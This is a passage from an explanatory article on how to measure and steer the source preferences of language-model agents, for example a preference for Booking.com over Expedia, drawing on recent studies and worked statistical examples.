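# Testing and Steering the Source Preferences of Language-Model Agents

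## What a source preference is, and how one might be changed

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model and tools such as a search engine to carry out a task in several steps. People use agents to shop, book travel and find things to read. Suppose a traveller asks one for a budget-friendly hotel in Madrid. The search returns ten results, including a hotel on Booking.com and another on Expedia, and both meet the traveller's requirements as far as the on-screen text shows. The agent is free to present both but presents only the one from Booking.com.

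One choice like this proves very little, but the pattern recurs. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on twelve models on 786 accommodation requests and several thousand more for shopping and for academic papers. Among hotels that met the same requirements, ten of the twelve models favoured Booking.com and six avoided Expedia.

### The agent's loop

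Each agent in that study began with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The instructions were to turn the request into a short keyword query, read the results, and submit the numbers of all the results that satisfied the request. For each query, the search tool returned up to ten results (a little under nine on average), each with a title, a snippet of text and a web address. The model then wrote out some reasoning and either submitted its selection, which ended the task, or searched again. It had five actions, enough for two searches and a selection.

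The agents could not open any of the pages and saw only each result's title, snippet and web address. The findings therefore apply most directly to agents that choose from a results page. An agent that reads each hotel's own page has more evidence to weigh against the name of the site.

An agent can identify the source of a search result from its web address and from any mention of the site's name in the title or snippet. Whatever a name like "booking.com" suggests about price or reliability comes from the model's training text. Song and colleagues saw agents use such associations when the results lacked information. If a shopper set a price limit and the snippet gave no price, agents sometimes justified picking a product from a favoured shop by saying that the shop was usually cheap.

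The search engine also affects which sources an agent uses, because it determines which sites appear and in what order. A measurement has to separate this effect from the agent's own preference.

### What counts as a source preference

Here, a source is the outlet, site, shop, journal or person to which an item is attributed. A source preference is a tendency to choose items from one source over equally good items from another. The word "preference" describes a pattern in the choices and does not imply that the model wants anything. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) say in *Whose Facts Win?* that models pick up human judgments of credibility from their training data, but that this does not make them entities with preferences of their own.

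Two other things can produce the same pattern. One is that the source has better items. If the hotels on Booking.com more often have the breakfast and the sea view that travellers ask for, an agent that keeps choosing them is doing its job. Song and colleagues therefore broke each request into separate requirements. They had another language model mark which requirements each result met, with addresses and site names removed from its input, and compared only results that met the same requirements. Human annotators agreed with this model about as often as they agreed with one another.

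Matching controls only for the attributes on the checklist. Two hotels may both count as "budget" and "in Madrid" even though one snippet is vivid and the other is a fragment. A preference that remains after matching could still be partly due to such differences, so the researchers also ran experiments that swapped the source labels on otherwise unchanged items.

Position in the list is the other effect that can be mistaken for a source preference. Language models often favour an item because of where it appears among the options. If a search engine usually put Booking.com near the top, an agent that favoured early results would seem to favour Booking.com. To control for this, Song and colleagues presented every list in all its rotations, so that each item occupied each place exactly once, and then compared items at the same place.

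### When a preference is warranted

Some source preferences are reasonable, because a source's name is evidence about quality. Someone who must choose between two medical papers and has no time to check either does reasonably well to take the one from the better journal. A preference is warranted to the extent that the source's name gives true information about quality that the rest of the result does not.

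A language model's preference for a source depends on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave language models pairs of research papers with equivalent content, attributed to different journals and conferences, and asked them to choose one. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but 19% for papers on computer vision. The pattern was similar for shops. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. The models' choices reflected something about what each source is good at, since a general preference for famous names would not produce drops that large.

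They did so imperfectly. For papers on computational linguistics, a physics and mathematics journal called *Symmetry* ranked above WMT, a conference devoted to machine translation. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its ordinary name but in only 53% under its handle on the social network X. The organisation was equally reliable in both cases, so the preference cannot depend only on quality.

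In a rare comparison with an outside standard, Liao and Cao (2026, *Brand-as-Memory*) tested how closely a model's ranking of news outlets by credibility matches that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for factual reporting. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, and rendered six neutral news articles as screenshots under the names of eight outlets. For each screenshot, they asked the model whether this was a credible news source and recorded how strongly it leaned towards "yes". The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. With only eight outlets the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.26 to 1.00), but the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

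The model leaned towards calling the *Daily Mail* credible, although Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a low rating. It also ranked the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Sun* in exactly the reverse of the website's order. Most of the headline figure of 0.88 therefore comes from telling the four respected outlets apart from the four tabloids. The ranking would help an agent choose between the BBC and the *National Enquirer*, but would mislead it if it had to choose between two of these British tabloids. Liao and Cao call the model's expectation "mostly-warranted", with local errors. That seems fair, subject to their own caution that Media Bias/Fact Check is itself contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

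Even an accurate expectation about a source is no longer justified once better evidence is available. If both products show their price, a shop's reputation for low prices should no longer matter to a shopper with a price limit. Models do not reliably make this adjustment. In the screenshot experiments, the model still judged articles under a respected masthead favourably, even when they relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. When Liao and Cao asked instead whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet. So the model could detect the weak sourcing, but gave it less weight than the outlet's name when judging credibility.

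Something similar may be true of hotels and shops. Song and colleagues found that sources whose items satisfied requests well tended to have higher preference scores, so the preference may reflect a real difference on average. But when the better item came from the less preferred site, agents often picked the worse one.

There is also a disagreement about values here that more data would not settle. Schuster and colleagues gave thirteen models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair contradicted each other on one fact, and the researchers attributed them to different types of invented sources. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users. Since the sources were invented, the models had no information about their track records, only the type of source.

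Schuster and colleagues consider arguments for and against using that ranking as a default. They hold that trust in institutions is generally good, and an agent with nothing else to go on needs some default. But lobbies can capture institutions, and institutions tend to reproduce a society's inequalities of race and gender. On those subjects, a marginalised individual may be a more credible witness than an institution, and a model that defers to official sources would drown that person out. The ranking does not always hold even in uncontroversial fields. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

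They conclude that no hierarchy of sources is right in every context. Khan and colleagues likewise decline to say whether the preferences they measured are desirable. Zero preference is therefore one possible target among several, and anyone who wants to change a preference has to argue for the target they choose.

### Three kinds of intervention

A language model computes its output from the text it is given, called the prompt, and from its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Each layer of the model produces intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers called activations. An intervention on a source preference can change the prompt, the weights or the activations, and who can carry it out depends on which of these it changes.

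Some interventions change the prompt by adding instructions or information. Song and colleagues tested two such changes in a shopping task. In one, they added the same acceptable price to two competing products, and in the other, they wrote in the system prompt that the less favoured shop usually sold cheap products. Either change made all five models they tested choose the favoured shop less often. Changing the prompt requires no access to the model's internals, so a user can do it in a request, a developer can do it in the system prompt, and whoever supplies the search results can add a missing fact. However, the model may not comply. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any particular news source, the instruction had little effect.

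Training changes the weights. The usual form is fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Song and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one and training makes the better answer more likely. They could make a model favour or avoid a shop by varying how often the shop's name accompanied the better product. Schuster and colleagues used LoRA, a lighter technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They wanted to stop a model from being swayed by mere repetition while keeping its existing ranking of sources.

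Fine-tuning requires suitable examples and either access to the model's weights or a provider willing to do the training for the customer. Its effect stays in the model, so no one has to remember to include an instruction.

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations while it runs, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. Liao and Cao found a direction in their model's activations that corresponded to low credibility, and pushed the activations that way whenever a respected outlet's name appeared. The name then had less influence on the model's verdict. Steering requires running the model on machines you control, with software that can change its activations, so customers who can only exchange text with a company's model cannot do it.

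Steering is not obviously the best tool, either, since a one-sentence instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect further. Liao and Cao claim that steering offers finer control, because its strength can be adjusted by degrees and it does not rely on the model following instructions.

### Who would want a shift

A user might want to change an agent's source preferences because they trust different sources than the agent does. A reader may value a local newspaper that the model ranks low, or a traveller may no longer want to use a particular booking site. Khan and colleagues suggest that users should be able to adjust or override the preferences of agents acting for them. These users may well want the agent to have a strong source preference, as long as it matches their own, and they can usually change it only through the prompt.

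The developer of a hotel-search agent has more ways to change a source preference and probably a different aim, which is for the agent to choose according to the request and consider the site only when it is informative to the traveller. Developers also have a longer-term reason to limit source preferences. Song and colleagues point out that if agents' selections end up in training data, existing preferences could grow and leave some sources overlooked even when their items are just as good.

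An auditor, whether a regulator or an independent researcher, changes the prompt or the label to find out what the preference depends on and whether a control that the developer advertises works. The auditor may have no target preference in mind. Khan and colleagues think source preferences raise questions of competition and fairness for regulators, because a small preference repeated across many users could redirect a lot of trade and attention.

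The sources also have an interest in what agents prefer. Expedia would presumably like agents to stop avoiding it, and a less scrupulous site could try to pass itself off under a trusted name, a risk that Khan and colleagues raise. Whether a change in an agent's choices counts as a success can therefore depend on which party is judging it.

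## Testing for a response and steering to a target are separate tasks

Suppose a developer adds a sentence to a hotel agent's system prompt telling it to judge each hotel on price and facilities and ignore the booking site. The agent then picks fewer hotels from Booking.com. The developer might claim that the agent's choices changed, that its source preference changed, or that the preference reached a stated target. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before.

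The developer can show that choices changed by running the same requests with and without the sentence and counting how often the agent picks each site. But an agent's picks can change while its source preference stays the same. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price in choosing between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. Its picks shifted from expensive sellers to cheap ones, but it may have chosen between sellers with the same price exactly as before.

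To show that an intervention changed the preference, the developer has to change only an item's source label and compare the results, both with and without the intervention. Showing that the preference reached a target also requires writing down the target and the acceptable error before running the test.

### The formulas and a worked example

The label effect, L, is the change in how often the agent chooses an item when only its displayed source changes:

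L = P(agent chooses the item under source A) − P(agent chooses the same item under source B)

Responsiveness, R, is the difference that the intervention makes to the label effect:

R = L with the intervention − L in the control condition

Steering error is how far the label effect then lies from the target:

Steering error = L with the intervention − target

The steering error is positive when L is above the target and negative when L is below it. The distance is the absolute value of this error.

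In an invented example, an agent sees the same hotels under the names of two booking sites, with and without an instruction to ignore the site.

| Condition | Chosen under site A | Chosen under site B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| With the instruction | 62% | 44% | 18 points |

Responsiveness is 18 − 30 = −12 points. If the target is no preference, the steering error is 18 − 0 = 18 points. The instruction changed the preference but did not steer it to the target. If the target were 20 points, the same change would have overshot it by only 2 points.

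The two rates in each row don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent with a list of results may select several hotels or none. If the agent must pick exactly one of two items, and each item carries each label equally often, the rates add up to 100%. An agent that picks site A in 60% of such pairs has a label effect of 60 − 40 = 20 points, and one that picks it in 50% has no preference.

In published results, an intervention often weakens a preference but leaves much of it in place. Song and colleagues found that Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, picked the product from the favoured shop in 95.7% of pairs. This fell to 83.2% when the system prompt stated that the other shop usually sold cheap products. The two products in a pair were not identical, so 50% is only roughly the point of no preference, but 83.2% is well above it.

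The statistical tests differ too. If the 95% confidence interval for R excludes zero, the preference probably responded. To claim successful steering, the developer needs the whole interval for the steering error to lie inside the acceptable range. Suppose the developer in the example accepts an error of up to 5 points either way. An interval from 12 to 24 points would rule out success, and one from −8 to 14 would be inconclusive. Finding no significant preference does not show that there is none. Song and colleagues warn about this in their classification, where "neutral" means they lack sufficient evidence of a preference in either direction. Under that definition, a small enough test would classify nearly every source as neutral.

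Averages can also hide errors. If the agent overvalues one site by 20 points and undervalues another by 20, the average error is zero even though the agent is wrong about both. The developer should therefore calculate the size of the error for each pair of sources, ignoring its direction, before averaging.

The control condition has to run alongside the intervention, with a prompt of similar form. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) encountered two reasons for this in *BiasBusters*, a study of how models choose between interchangeable APIs, which are online services that a program can call, for example to fetch a weather forecast. Rewording the system prompt sometimes radically changed how often GPT-3.5 chose each API, although the new wording had nothing to do with any provider. DeepSeek's results also varied strangely between runs, and the researchers later realised that the company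 had silently updated the model partway through. A developer who compared last month's control with this month's intervention could mistake either effect for a response.

### Changing the choices without changing the preference

Blankenstein and colleagues also tested a remedy that evens out an agent's choices without changing the model's preference. They assembled ten groups of five APIs that do the same job and wrote 100 requests for each group. A model with no reason to favour any API would choose each one a fifth of the time. They measured the departure from this by adding up the absolute differences between each API's share and one fifth, then halving the total. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to change to make the shares equal, which is 0 for equal shares and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same API. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37.

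The remedy adds a second model, Qwen3-14B, which reads the request and lists the APIs that can handle it. A random draw then picks one, and the original model receives only that API. For GPT-4.1 mini, the measure of uneven choice fell from 0.338 to 0.108.

The original model's preference did not change, because its weights stayed the same and it no longer had any alternatives to choose between. If a developer removes the filter or uses the same model in another product, the uneven choices will return. Whether the remedy reduces the label effect depends on what counts as the agent. L should be close to zero for the whole system, including the filter and the random draw, as long as the filter does not use names, but it is unchanged for the original model alone. Users care about the whole system, but an auditor who certifies the model for use elsewhere would be wrong to rely on the whole system's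 L.

In a separate test with eight candidates per request, the filter almost never let through an unsuitable API, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two were suitable. The researchers acknowledge that if the filter leaves out suitable APIs from some providers more often than others, it has a source preference of its own. Random selection also has a drawback when the suitable options are not equally good. If two hotels meet a traveller's requirements and one is $50 cheaper, random selection will book the more expensive one half the time.

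Uneven choices do not necessarily show a label effect. The APIs in a group differed in their descriptions as well as their names, and the models' choices shifted more when the researchers scrambled the descriptions than when they scrambled the names. Some of the original 0.338 therefore probably reflects the wording of the descriptions and has little to do with the provider.

Conversely, a preference can move without changing the final choice. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied whether a model answers from a retrieved passage or from its own memory when the two conflict. This differs from a preference between shops or newspapers, but both can be measured the same way. They recorded the model's score for the passage's answer minus its score for the remembered answer. Adjusting the activations of OLMo-2, an open model, shifted this difference in the intended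 direction on average but changed only 215 of 1,000 answers. Counting changed answers would miss any shift too small to change the answer.

### Choosing the target

Zero source preference is the simplest target. It treats every source alike, requires no outside authority and is easy to check. It suits interchangeable items, like the weather APIs. It does not require the agent to choose each source equally often, because equal shares would leave travellers with worse rooms whenever one site has better hotels.

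The main argument against a target of zero is that some source preferences are warranted. Another is that a useless agent can meet it. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York. Five of them picked whichever hotel came first at least 88% of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B did so every time. A model that always picks the first hotel has a label effect of exactly zero, because it ignores the label and everything else. Anyone who aims for zero should also check that the agent still responds to item quality.

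An outside rating, such as Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news outlets, lets the agent keep the warranted part of its preference. Critics can inspect and dispute the rating. But many kinds of source have no such rating, and a rating usually ranks sources without specifying how strong the preference should be. Media Bias/Fact Check places Reuters above the *Daily Mail*, but its ranking doesn't determine whether an agent should choose the same article 5 points or 50 points more often under the Reuters name. Somebody has to decide how large that difference should be, and the decision matters at least as much as the ranking. Ratings also change, so Liao and Cao recommend comparing against a dated copy.

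Matching a rating also requires a more precise intervention than removing a preference does. Correcting the *Daily Mail*'s place in Liao and Cao's model, for example, means moving one outlet relative to the others. Their activation steering could not do this because it acted on credibility in general, so it weakened the whole preference without adjusting individual outlets.

When an agent works for a user, the most obvious target is that user's own ranking of sources. However, few people have a considered opinion on more than a handful of booking sites. An agent that follows a user's ranking will also repeat the user's mistakes and show them less from sources they have never heard of. That may be acceptable for personal shopping, but for medical information I would want an outside standard to limit how far the agent follows the user's ranking.

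A user's ranking gives the order of their preferences but, like a rating, not their strength. Kireyev's method suggests a way round this. He fitted a model that weights each hotel attribute by how much it affects the agent's choices. Dividing the weight on review scores by the weight on price shows how much extra the agent will in effect pay for one more review point. At a nightly rate of about $250, the figure was $107 for GPT-5.4 and $500 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. The same division could put a price on a source preference. A traveller could then ask the agent to favour a certain site unless booking there costs over $10 a night more, which is much easier to state than a difference between two probabilities. The dollar figures changed with the format of the prompt, though, so the developer would have to set and test the target in the same format.

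### Dose and reversal

A dose is the strength of an intervention, such as the length of a steering vector or the share of training examples that favour a source. Testing several doses shows more than switching an intervention on and off. Song and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B in which an invented shop's name accompanied the better product in 20%, 50% or 80% of the examples. On new pairs of equally good products, the three versions picked that shop 26.5%, 49.4% and 73.8% of the time. This steady increase is hard to attribute to chance, and it also helps a developer choose a dose to reach a target. If the relationship is roughly linear between the 50% and 80% doses, a developer who wants the shop to be picked 60% of the time could start with about 63% of the examples favouring it.

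An intervention can change a model's choices at first and then have little further effect. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B on 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text full of references to one API. The model chose that API 0.6% of the time before this training, 12.2% after a third of the text, 12.2% after two thirds, and 12.8% at the end. A single test at the end would have shown a clear response, but the intermediate results suggest that more of the same text would not raise the API to an equal share of 20%.

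A developer who tries many doses and reports the best one will tend to overstate how well the method works, because some of that dose's success will be luck. Yu and colleagues avoided this by specifying nine doses, zero and four in each direction, before testing on questions they had not used to construct the intervention. For steering to a target, the developer can choose a dose on one set of items and measure the steering error on another.

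Reversal can mean withdrawing the intervention or applying its opposite. When the developer removes an instruction or a steering vector, L should return to its control level. If it does not, something else has changed, perhaps the model or the search results. This check is less informative for fine-tuning, because reloading the old weights restores the old model by definition.

A developer can apply the opposite intervention to test whether the preference moves both ways, which reaching a target in the middle may require. Moving it in one direction is sometimes easier than in the other. In Liao and Cao's model, adding a feature associated with low credibility to the *New York Times* lowered its score by 3.63, while adding a feature associated with high credibility to the *National Enquirer* raised its score by only 1.62. Song and colleagues' results also show movement both ways, but each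 version started from the same untrained preference, so the results do not establish that a second round of training can undo a first.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Those credibility scores are in log-odds, a scale that is useful when rates approach 0% or 100%. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about +2.2, and 10% has about −2.2.

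Percentage points compress differences in log-odds near 0% and 100%. In Liao and Cao's data, the *New York Times* scored 6.32 in log-odds and the BBC 3.91, a difference of 2.41. The corresponding probabilities of calling the outlet credible are 99.8% and 98.0%, less than 2 points apart. The *Daily Mail* at 1.48 and *The Sun* at −0.66 differ by slightly less in log-odds, 2.14, but their probabilities are 81% and 34%, a gap of 47 points. Someone working in percentage points would conclude that the model hardly distinguishes the *New York Times* from the BBC, even though their log-odds differ by more than those of the two tabloids.

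The same compression affects responsiveness. The API that rose from 0.6% to 12.2% gained under 12 points, but its log-odds rose by 3.1, enough to take it from 50% to about 96%. The choice of scale matters less in the middle of the range. In the invented hotel example, the label effect falls by 40% in points and by 42% in log-odds.

I would report changes in both percentage points and log-odds. Percentage points measure the bookings a site gains or loses, which is what travellers and regulators care about, while log-odds allow a fairer comparison between models that start from different rates. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so a report should also give the raw counts.

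Neither scale distinguishes a change in an agent's preferences from a drop in its consistency. Kireyev points out that a model that chooses more consistently will have larger log-odds weights on everything, including price and quality. By the same logic, an intervention that makes choices more random will shrink the label effect even if the agent's priorities stay the same. Blankenstein and colleagues found something similar when they raised GPT-3.5's temperature, a setting that adds randomness to a model's output. Their combined measure of bias towards particular APIs and list positions fell from about 0.350 to 0.285, while the pattern of favourites stayed much the same.

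Kireyev compares one weight with another because a general loss of consistency shrinks both by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. If an instruction reduces the effects of the booking site and price by 42% each, the agent has probably become less consistent. If only the booking site's effect falls, the instruction has changed the source preference itself.

### Separating a miss from a side effect

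The steering error defined above concerns only the source preference. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, developed a broader measure that also counts unwanted changes. They asked models to rewrite texts, for instance to make them harder to read but no more formal, and scored each text on several qualities. They treated these scores as coordinates and defined the total error as the straight-line distance between the scores the user asked for and those of the text the model produced.

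They split that distance into two parts. The first lies along the direction of the requested change and shows whether the model moved too little or too far. They divide it by the size of the requested change and call the result miscalibration. The second part is perpendicular to that direction and consists of side effects. They divide it by the size of the change that actually occurred.

In the hotel example, suppose that before the instruction the agent chose the better of two hotels 40 points more often than the worse one, and the developer wanted to lower L, the source preference, from 30 to 0 without changing that advantage. After the instruction, L is 18 and the better hotel's advantage is 34 points. Miscalibration is 18/30 = 0.6. L moved by 12 points and the advantage by 6, a total movement of √(12² + 6²), or about 13.4, so the side-effect score is 6/13.4 = 0.45. Since the result depends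 on the units of each dimension, Chang and colleagues first put all their qualities on a scale from 0 to 1.

They found that reducing miscalibration can increase side effects, and vice versa. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite texts, rewarding each for low miscalibration, few side effects or a small total error. Rewarding only low miscalibration cut the miscalibration score from 0.99 to 0.54 but raised the side-effect score from 0.15 to 0.37. Rewarding only the absence of side effects cut the side-effect score to 0.03 but raised miscalibration to 1.46. The untrained model copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which trivially avoids side effects.

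These figures come from rewriting text and do not predict how large the side effects of changing a source preference will be. But measuring side effects alone would be misleading there too, since an instruction that an agent ignores has no side effects. When Chang and colleagues rewarded a small total error, miscalibration fell to 0.29 and the side-effect score ended at 0.16, about where it started.

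## Measuring the preference an agent starts with

The simplest way to look for a source preference is to count how often each source appears in an agent's answers. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) did this for news in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every evening for a week, they asked three models with web search for the latest stories on 24 topics and compared the linked outlets with those on Google News. GPT-4o-Mini linked to about 11 different outlets per topic, while Google News showed almost 20.

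That difference matters to readers, who see fewer outlets, but it does not establish a source preference. GPT-4o-Mini may have favoured some outlets, but its search tool may also have returned only a few, or the outlets it linked to may have had the best articles. Minici and colleagues did not compare the articles the model linked to with the ones it passed over, so their counts cannot separate these explanations. Song and colleagues used a procedure designed to separate them.

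### Requests, sources and matched items

Song and colleagues built a set of 4,822 requests from existing test collections: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for academic papers. The accommodation collection held only 214 requests, so they wrote four variants of 143 of them, each with a different location. For example, "Budget-friendly hotel in Madrid" became "budget-friendly hotel in Toronto".

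Each agent wrote its own search query, so the researchers did not choose the sources. This keeps the test close to ordinary use, but the test can only measure sites that the search engine returns. A developer interested in one small booking site may have to write requests that make it appear in the results. Sources were identified by the domain in each result's web address, so some companies count as two sources. The travel site Travelmyth, for example, has two addresses, and GPT-5.4-nano's preference score was −10 for the .com address and +14 for the .co.uk address.

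The next step was to establish which items were equally good. The shopping requests came with a list of requirements. For hotels and papers, a language model extracted the requirements and people reviewed them. The model was told to keep only requirements a reader could check, so it shortened "good breakfast" to "breakfast" and dropped "quiet". After the source-blind judging described earlier, two items from different sources formed a matched pair if they appeared in the same list of results and met exactly the same requirements.

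Matching covers only what is on the checklist, so any two hotels that serve breakfast will match for a traveller who wants a quiet hotel with a good breakfast. When a page listed several hotels, the judging model counted a requirement as met if any of them met it. A page of ten hotels could therefore match a page about one hotel that met every requirement, even if none of the ten did.

The judging model also made mistakes, agreeing with a human annotator on 85% to 89% of individual requirements. Accommodation requests had about three requirements each, so a matched pair depended on about six judgments. If disagreements were independent, an annotator would agree with all six only about half the time. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but mistakes that are more common for one source would bias the comparison. For instance, a site whose snippets sound complete might get credit for features its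 hotels lack.

### Rotating the list

To control for position, Song and colleagues saved the page of results from each search and had the agent choose from every rotation of it. Each rotation moves the last item to the top and the others down one place, so a list of nine items needs nine runs.

In an invented example, hotel A is on Booking.com, hotel B is on Expedia, and hotel C is on some other site.

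| Run | First | Second | Third | Agent selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B | A and C |
| 3 | B | C | A | B |

A was in first place in run 1, and B was in first place in run 3. The agent selected both, so they tie. In second place, it selected A (run 2) but not B (run 1), so A wins. In third place, it selected neither, which is another tie. Scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1 gives A an average of 1/3, or 33 points. That equals the share of runs in which the agent selected A (two of three) minus the share in which it selected B (one of three).

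Rotation takes far fewer runs than trying every possible order, which would take 362,880 runs for nine items. However, it leaves most items with the same neighbours. Hotel B comes directly after hotel A in two of the three runs above. If a hotel looks better when it follows a poor one, rotation will not remove that advantage. Shuffling the list at random a few times would help check for this.

Song and colleagues dropped every run in which the agent selected nothing, because such a run gives no evidence of which source it favours. This seems to have affected some models much more than others. Gemini-3.7-Flash contributed comparisons from 785 of the 1,500 shopping requests and Llama-4-Maverick from 1,466, probably because Gemini more often rejected every result. Dropping these runs could distort a test of an intervention. If an instruction makes an agent pickier, the remaining runs will cover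 a different set of requests from those in the control condition. A developer should therefore report how many runs were dropped in each condition, or compare only the requests that produced a selection in both.

### Turning choices into a score

The average result for a source depends on which other sources it met. A site that mostly appears next to weak rivals will look strong. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this in much the same way that chess ratings account for the strength of a player's opponents. It gives each source s a rating, β_s. When an item from source s meets an item from source t, the probabilities of the three outcomes are proportional to:

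- s wins: exp(β_s)
- t wins: exp(β_t)
- tie: ν × exp((β_s + β_t)/2)

The number ν determines how common ties are, and each model has its own ν in each domain. Song and colleagues found the ratings and the ν that make the observed results most probable, then shifted the ratings so that they averaged 0.

Ratings are hard to interpret on their own, so they converted each one into a preference score, τ. This is the probability that an item from the source wins against an average source, minus the probability that it loses:

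τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β/2))

A score of +10 means that the agent should select the source's items 10 percentage points more often than those of an average source.

Suppose a booking site is compared with an average source 100 times, and wins 33, loses 18 and ties 49. With only two sources, we can work out the ratings by hand. The site's rating is ln(33/18), or about 0.6, and ν is 49/√(33 × 18), or about 2. Since exp(0.6) is 1.82 and exp(0.3) is 1.35, the score is 0.82 / (1.82 + 1 + 2.70) = 0.82/5.52, or about +15 points, the same as subtracting the losses from the wins.

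The Bradley–Terry model is useful when a second site is never compared directly with the average source. Suppose this site is compared with the first site 100 times and also wins 33, loses 18 and ties 49. Subtracting losses from wins would give it +15 as well, even though its opponent was better than average. The model adds the second site's advantage over the first to the first site's advantage over the average source, which gives the second site a rating of 1.2 and a score of +29.

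This correction is unnecessary if every source is compared with every other source equally often. Khan and colleagues set up their study that way and reported just the percentage of comparisons that each source won. A live search engine does not return all sources equally often.

Ties reduce the score. If ν were 10 in the first example, the site would still win almost twice as often as it lost, but its score would fall from +15 to +5. An agent that selects nearly everything or very little will tie often, which makes it harder to compare models. Song and colleagues report that newer models in the Qwen and Llama families have stronger preferences. Across twelve common sources, the scores of Qwen3.5-27B average 19 points in size, and those of the older Qwen2.5-32B average 12. Some of that gap could arise because the two models select different numbers of items. Comparing the ratings as well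 as the scores would help determine whether it does.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one number per source can predict the result for every pair. Song and colleagues checked this by comparing the predicted and observed results for each pair of sources. The typical error, in the same units as the preference score, was about 5 to 12 points, depending on the model and domain. Part of this is sampling noise, but the error is not small compared with a score of 15. The scores give a good overview of which sources an agent favours, but a developer who wants to change how an agent chooses between Booking.com and Expedia should also measure that pair directly.

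### What the scores showed

Song and colleagues reported scores for the four most frequent sources in each domain, giving 144 combinations of model and source across 12 models. In 110 of them, the score differed significantly from that of an average source, under a test that accounted for correlation between comparisons from the same request. The median score was +15 points for the favoured sources and −18 for the avoided ones.

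The share is much lower for less common sources. The full results for every source with enough data to rate add up to 1,336 significant preferences among 8,688 combinations, or 15%. Many of these sources appeared in only a few lists, so the test would detect only the largest preferences. The results therefore establish that preferences are widespread among sites that dominate search results, but how common they are among other sites remains largely uncertain.

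The models mostly agreed. For each of ten of the twelve common sources, no model favoured the source while another avoided it. All twelve models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Among sources of academic papers, every model gave the blogging site Medium a negative score, from −5 to −26.

The two exceptions were Amazon and eBay. GPT-5.4-nano scored eBay at −18, while GPT-5.6-Luna, also from OpenAI, scored it at +23. Switching between models from the same company could therefore reverse a preference, so a developer who changes models needs to measure the baseline again.

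Some of the largest scores probably reflect good judgment. Most models avoided six of the twenty most frequent shopping sources: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. None of these is mainly a shop, and someone buying a rug has good reason to prefer a product page to a video, even if both mention the right size and colour. In accommodation, Facebook's scores ran from −19 to −52, lower than those of any booking site in the top four. The matching could not account for whether a user could book through a source, because the checklist did not include it.

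Comparisons between two sites of the same kind are more convincing. Llama-4-Maverick scored Booking.com at +10 and Expedia at −21, although both offer hotel bookings. But the hotels also differed, so only hiding or swapping the labels can show how much of the gap comes from the site's name.

### When the better item comes from the less favoured source

A preference that only breaks ties between equally good items would do users little harm. To test whether the preferences also lead an agent to select worse items, Song and colleagues paired items that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better item met. They then counted how often the agent selected the worse item, using only comparisons in which it selected exactly one of the two.

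| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item won (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

The agents usually picked the better item when neither source had a significant preference score. But they picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time when it came from a favoured source and the better one came from an avoided source.

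The preference changes the log-odds by almost the same amount when it opposes quality (2.2) as when it agrees with it (2.4), although the changes look very different in percentage points (a rise of 49 and a fall of 17). The neutral result of 19% corresponds to log-odds of about −1.45, and the size of that figure is roughly the effect of meeting one extra requirement. Moving from neutral sources to a favoured and an avoided one therefore had about one and a half times the effect of meeting one more requirement. This is only a rough estimate, because the three medians come from different pairs of items.

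The 68% figure applies only to comparisons in which the favoured source had the worse item, rather than to all searches, and such comparisons were relatively rare. For Llama-4-Maverick in the shopping task, the favoured source had the worse item in 338 of the decided comparisons and the better item in 2,202. Favoured sources tended to satisfy requests well, so they often had the better item.

The problem with Facebook and YouTube affects this test too. A Facebook post may mention one more required feature than a shop's product page and still be less useful to someone who wants to buy. The results suggest this may matter, because avoided sources had a larger effect than favoured ones. In shopping, GLM-5.3-Flash chose the worse item in 84% of decided comparisons when that item came from a neutral source and the better one came from an avoided source. It chose the worse item in only 32% when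 that item came from a favoured source and the better one came from a neutral source. Most other models showed the same pattern. Repeating the test with pairs of shops or booking sites would give a fairer estimate of how often users end up with something worse because of the source.

### Measuring preference between conflicting facts

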